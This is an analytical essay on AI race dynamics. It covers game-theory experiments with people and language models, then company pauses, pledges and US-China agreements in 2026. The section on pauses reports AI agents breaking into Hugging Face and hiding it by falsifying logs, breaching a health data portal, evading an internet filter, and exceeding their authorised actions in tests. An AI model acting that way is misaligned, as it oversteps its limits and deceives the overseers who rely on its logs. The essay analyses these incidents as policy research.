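The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which would be the last. The company that had gone further won 100 points, or if the two were level, each got 50. A "setback" could then wipe out everything the winner had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner that had been unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent chance. The loser faced no setback and kept what it had earned in the rounds.

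Over the whole race, safe development can pay better. If each player makes the same choice throughout a race of average length (nine rounds), the expected payoffs are:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe against a safe rival (T) | Both safe (C) | Both unsafe (R) | Safe against an unsafe rival (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Both prefer a mutual race |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
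| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

When the maximum risk is 60 per cent, a player should act safely only if it is at least 68 per cent confident that its rival will too. When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, 3 per cent confidence is enough, so players should be much more careful.

Domingos and Han's own evolutionary model, in which players can also copy their rival's last move, shows the same contrast. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the model's main setting, players make the unsafe choice 98 per cent of the time when the maximum is 60 per cent and 2 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent.

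The people in the experiment showed no such change. Domingos and Han had registered this comparison in advance and found no significant difference between the two groups. People's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict how they raced either. Domingos and Han later added the version with a 10 per cent maximum, for which their model predicted a clearer contrast, but the level of risk still made no significant difference after the first round.

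In the analysis, which covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the rival's previous move mattered more. When two players were level, a player who had just made a safe choice had about 1.8 times the odds of making an unsafe one next if the rival's last choice had been unsafe rather than safe. That would raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. People who started the race with an unsafe choice were also more likely to make unsafe choices later.

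The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to be unsafe, but this result is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out players' first choices (p = 0.113). It also applies only when both players had just been safe. For a player who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction.

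The rules could produce this effect even if players didn't fear losing. A player who is sure to lose can't suffer a setback, so the player gains an extra 1.4 points a round by being unsafe, at no risk. Domingos and Han acknowledge that they looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had failed, and that the patterns do not establish what caused people's choices. Han received funding for this research from the Future of Life Institute.

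The evolutionary model fits people's behaviour only when its players learn very little. At the best-fitting setting, a player who sees another earn 30 points more has a 57 per cent chance of copying that player's strategy, hardly better than a coin toss. People in the experiment seem to have responded to each other much more than to the payoffs.

### The same race with language models

Pham and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. They collected 60 records of play from each of seven models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared them with 340 records from the human experiment. Most of the seven are small, cheap models rather than their makers' best.

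| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, came between the other two Gemini models.

People's play varied much more than any one model's. A clustering program found eleven common patterns of play, and people used all of them. Every Claude Opus 5 record, and 93 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's, fell into two patterns, both starting with a round in which both players were safe. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe almost as often as people were, but about half its records matched none of the eleven patterns.

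The models also differed in what influenced their choices. Pham and colleagues measured the influence of five factors on each player. The rival's previous move accounted for 48 per cent of the total influence on people and 51 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano was influenced most by how far ahead or behind it was, and two Gemini models were influenced most by the level of risk.

The models played against copies of themselves, so a cautious model always faced a cautious rival. A model that mostly copies its rival's moves could look safe in these races but race hard against a more aggressive opponent.

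A language model can also make plausible moves without being able to work out their consequences. Pham and colleagues tested this on another small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff 17 per cent. When they gave it a card with the correct payoffs and risks for the current round, the share of its choices that were unsafe rose from 52 to 61 per cent, although the margins of error overlap.

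In another test, the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and retold the game as several stories. The story changed Qwen's choices in six comparisons when P meant safe but in none when Q did, although the game was the same. The audit did not cover the seven models in the table, so it is unclear how well those models understood the race.

The way a model's instructions described the company's chief executive could affect its behaviour more than the company's position in the race. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 6 per cent of the time when it was leading with a cautious executive, and 63 per cent when it was leading with one who liked risk. Without any description, it was unsafe more often in last place (33 per cent) than in the lead (20 per cent), but with the risk-loving executive it was unsafe more often in the lead. Anyone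 using language models to simulate a race between governments would therefore need to check how much the results depended on the wording of the instructions.

### From a game to a government

Neither study includes the shared hazard central to most of the models in earlier sections, so a player's only reason to worry about a reckless rival is that the rival might win. The loser also keeps some earnings, whereas a government may fear that losing would leave it at its rival's mercy.

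Unlike governments, players also see exactly how far the rival has got, how much risk it has taken and what it did in the last round. They cannot hide a programme, sign a treaty, send inspectors, attack a data centre or leave the race. They choose alone, within one session and for small sums, while a government decides over years, through officials who disagree with one another and may lose their jobs.

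The largest gap is that the experiments can't show which game the United States and China are in. The experimenters chose the payoffs, so the results only show how people behave in a known game.

If officials behave like the players, seeing a rival slow down may influence them more than hearing that the risk is 90 per cent rather than 60.

### Pauses after a company's own incidents

Companies have made real choices with much larger stakes, and OpenAI's were the most damaging on record in 2026. In July, nearly 700 of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to hide this by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

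OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning used to prepare its newest models for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for successful results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so the August pause did not delay the product for long.

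In late September, OpenAI began a second, broader pause, stopping other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed the pause to an agent that got round an internet filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

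These decisions delayed OpenAI and probably lost it sales while its rivals went on building. A prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma both predict that an actor will race if its rivals are racing, so neither explains them. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI itself was at risk. An agent that breaks into other organisations' computers can drive away its developer's customers and expose the developer to lawsuits before it threatens humanity. That private risk lowers the payoff from racing whether or not rivals race, as a setback does in Domingos and Han's game.

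Even a small risk to itself can give a lab reason to stop alone. In Gan's model of three labs, a lab that does so for two weeks loses about 1.3 per cent of its expected value. Stopping is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an incident that would ruin the lab by at least 1.3 percentage points.

The effect of legal pressure is harder to separate from that of the incidents. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September, and an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers on 30 September. Both became public after the August pause, but OpenAI could have foreseen them at the time. By late September, a new incident and the threat of legal trouble both gave it reason to stop.

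Anthropic behaved similarly. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. These positions are consistent if he saw the problem as a fault in Meta's product rather than a danger created by the race.

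Rivalry may explain why these pauses were short and covered only some of each company's work, but it explains little about when they began. OpenAI made resuming conditional on having better safeguards, not on its rivals stopping too.

### Pledges that depend on others

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional safety commitment, citing competition from rivals. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would now pause development for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

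That condition makes sense in the models, where a leader can wait for some time before a rival catches up. It also makes a pause least likely in a close race, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least safety. Commercial pressure could have produced the same policy, since a promise to stop even if rivals continued would worry investors and customers, regardless of what Anthropic believed about the shared danger.

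In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for coordination across the industry and between countries, but Anthropic promised to take only one step alone, admitting outside evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

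Altman's promise is a clear case of one company answering another's restraint with its own, but neither company slowed down. Embedded evaluators cost little compared with training a model, and they may reassure customers and regulators. Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. The launch did not break a promise, since pacing does not rule out new models, but it means Anthropic had not yet made any visible sacrifice as a result of the call for pacing.

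OpenAI also asked for mandatory national safety rules that September. A company that wants to slow down but can't trust its competitors has a good reason to ask for such rules, since they would bind its competitors too. A large company may also welcome rules that smaller rivals would find expensive to follow.

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A company can comply with every term and still develop AI as fast as before.

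The accord therefore barely changes the payoffs from racing and abstaining. Signing did not slow any company down, so rivalry gave none of them a reason to refuse. Legal and political pressure explains the terms better than rivalry does. A company that later faces a lawsuit can point to its auditor, and a voluntary agreement may persuade Congress that a law is unnecessary. The summer's incidents made both kinds of protection more valuable.

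### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The US and Chinese governments have also made agreements that don't limit the speed of AI development. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

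Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done. He said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

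On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

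Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump announced they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that AI makes, and not to let AI carry out major military actions by itself. Xi spoke more generally in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), calling for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and saying that AI must always remain under human control.

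Reports from Shenzhen describe an agreement between the leaders, not a result of the officials' dialogue. It is unclear whether the officials held their own round in November as planned. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work or be monitored. The governments also have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

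The military understanding may hold even without inspectors, because both governments already have their own reasons to keep people in charge of their weapons. An AI system that started a war by mistake would endanger the country that built it. The governments would be tempted to break the understanding if AI became so much faster than people that keeping them involved risked losing a battle.

It also places no limit on development. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States "must stay ahead". He argued that Chinese models are already helping people carry out cyberattacks and that America's best defence is to keep its own laboratories at the frontier, which treats racing as the best response to a rival that races.

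The new American rule on chips that Chinese companies rent overseas came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to it. Trump said afterwards that he wanted to sell China only older chips, and that he would accept selling none, although he thought China would then make its own. The talks on safety continued during the dispute over chips, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported was still unresolved.

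Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations could support. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to think it can catch up. As the bargaining examples showed, if both countries are optimistic about winning, there may be no treaty that satisfies them. George Chen, a consultant who attended events around the Shenzhen summit, suggested starting with easier subjects such as farm trade, partly to build trust. That might help if distrust is the main obstacle, but not if each country would rather race than abstain even when it trusted the other.

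### How an incident channel affects the race

An incident channel can make an accident less harmful. One government could warn the other that a cyberattack came from a runaway system, not its army, and the two could respond together before the damage spread. This is a clear benefit if both countries are going to race anyway. In the two-state example, if the risk of catastrophe is 11 per cent and the channel reduces the loss from 9 to 8, the payoff from a mutual race rises from −0.99 to −0.88.

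However, the same improvement raises the payoff from racing alone from −0.10 to 0.01, while mutual restraint is still worth 0, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The effect is small and matters only if the two countries are close to the line between the games. That makes it a poor reason to oppose the channel, though it does count against treating the channel as a step towards slowing the race.

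The channel could lead there indirectly if governments used it to learn about each other's AI development. A government that reported its accidents honestly would reveal something about what its companies were building, which could make its later promises easier to believe. But it might report as little as possible to avoid revealing this. Triolo told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspections.

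### Which game the record fits

In 2026, companies and governments mostly expected their rivals to race. An actor that expects this will race whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, so we can't tell from much of the record which game they were playing.

| Observation | Game it fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment tended to copy their rival's last move | Trust dilemma, or a repeated prisoner's dilemma | The best choice depends on the rival |
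| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone | Both | Abstaining alone is the worst result in each |
| Company leaders prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race | Both | Mutual restraint beats a mutual race in each |
| Altman matched Amodei's promise on evaluators | Trust dilemma, weakly | He answered restraint with restraint, but at little cost |
| OpenAI asked for mandatory rules | Prisoner's dilemma, weakly | Reassurance alone would be enough in a trust dilemma |
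| Google announced a new model while OpenAI was pausing | Prisoner's dilemma, weakly | It kept racing while a rival held back |
| Six companies signed an accord without a speed limit | Both | Signing does not require restraint |
| The United States tightened chip limits before talks | Both | It weakens a rival that Washington expects to race |
| The two countries agreed on an incident channel | Both | They benefit from it even while racing |
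| OpenAI paused while its rivals raced | Neither | The danger to OpenAI itself explains it better |

The Google case comes closest to a real test. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models by 25 September, and five days later Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, at first with restricted access. But Google must have prepared the model long before, and could expect OpenAI to resume within weeks or months. Even a company in a trust dilemma would keep going if it thought its rival's pause was temporary. A year-long pause that rivals could verify would be much better evidence.

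The American government's conduct may fit neither game, because both games assume that each side prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that at his summit with Xi, Trump called AI almost entirely positive, with some negative aspects that needed care, and said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. He later said he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd.

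Those statements suggest a belief that the danger is small and the prize is large. In the earlier example of a government that sees little danger (W = 1, L = −0.2 and D = 9), a mutual race is better than mutual restraint if the risk of catastrophe is below about 4.3 per cent. Between 4.3 and 10 per cent, the government is in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10 per cent it is in a stag hunt.

One government with such beliefs is enough to keep two countries racing. Suppose the United States puts the risk at 2 per cent and China at 20. The United States gains by racing whatever China does. China would abstain if the United States did, but it can see that the United States won't, so it does better by racing too. An observer might conclude that the two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma, although neither of them was. Inspections and promises would not help until the United States raised its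 estimate of the danger, because distrust of China is not what keeps it racing.

That estimate may have begun to change. On 20 November, Trump said that the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". KJZZ described his guardrails announcement as a new step for a president who had insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China. The announcement followed a growing number of technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. It also followed elections in which voters of both parties opposed the unchecked growth of data centres. Trump may have made the announcement because he feared AI or because he feared the voters. If he feared AI, he should be willing to accept a limit that hurts American companies, provided China accepts it too.
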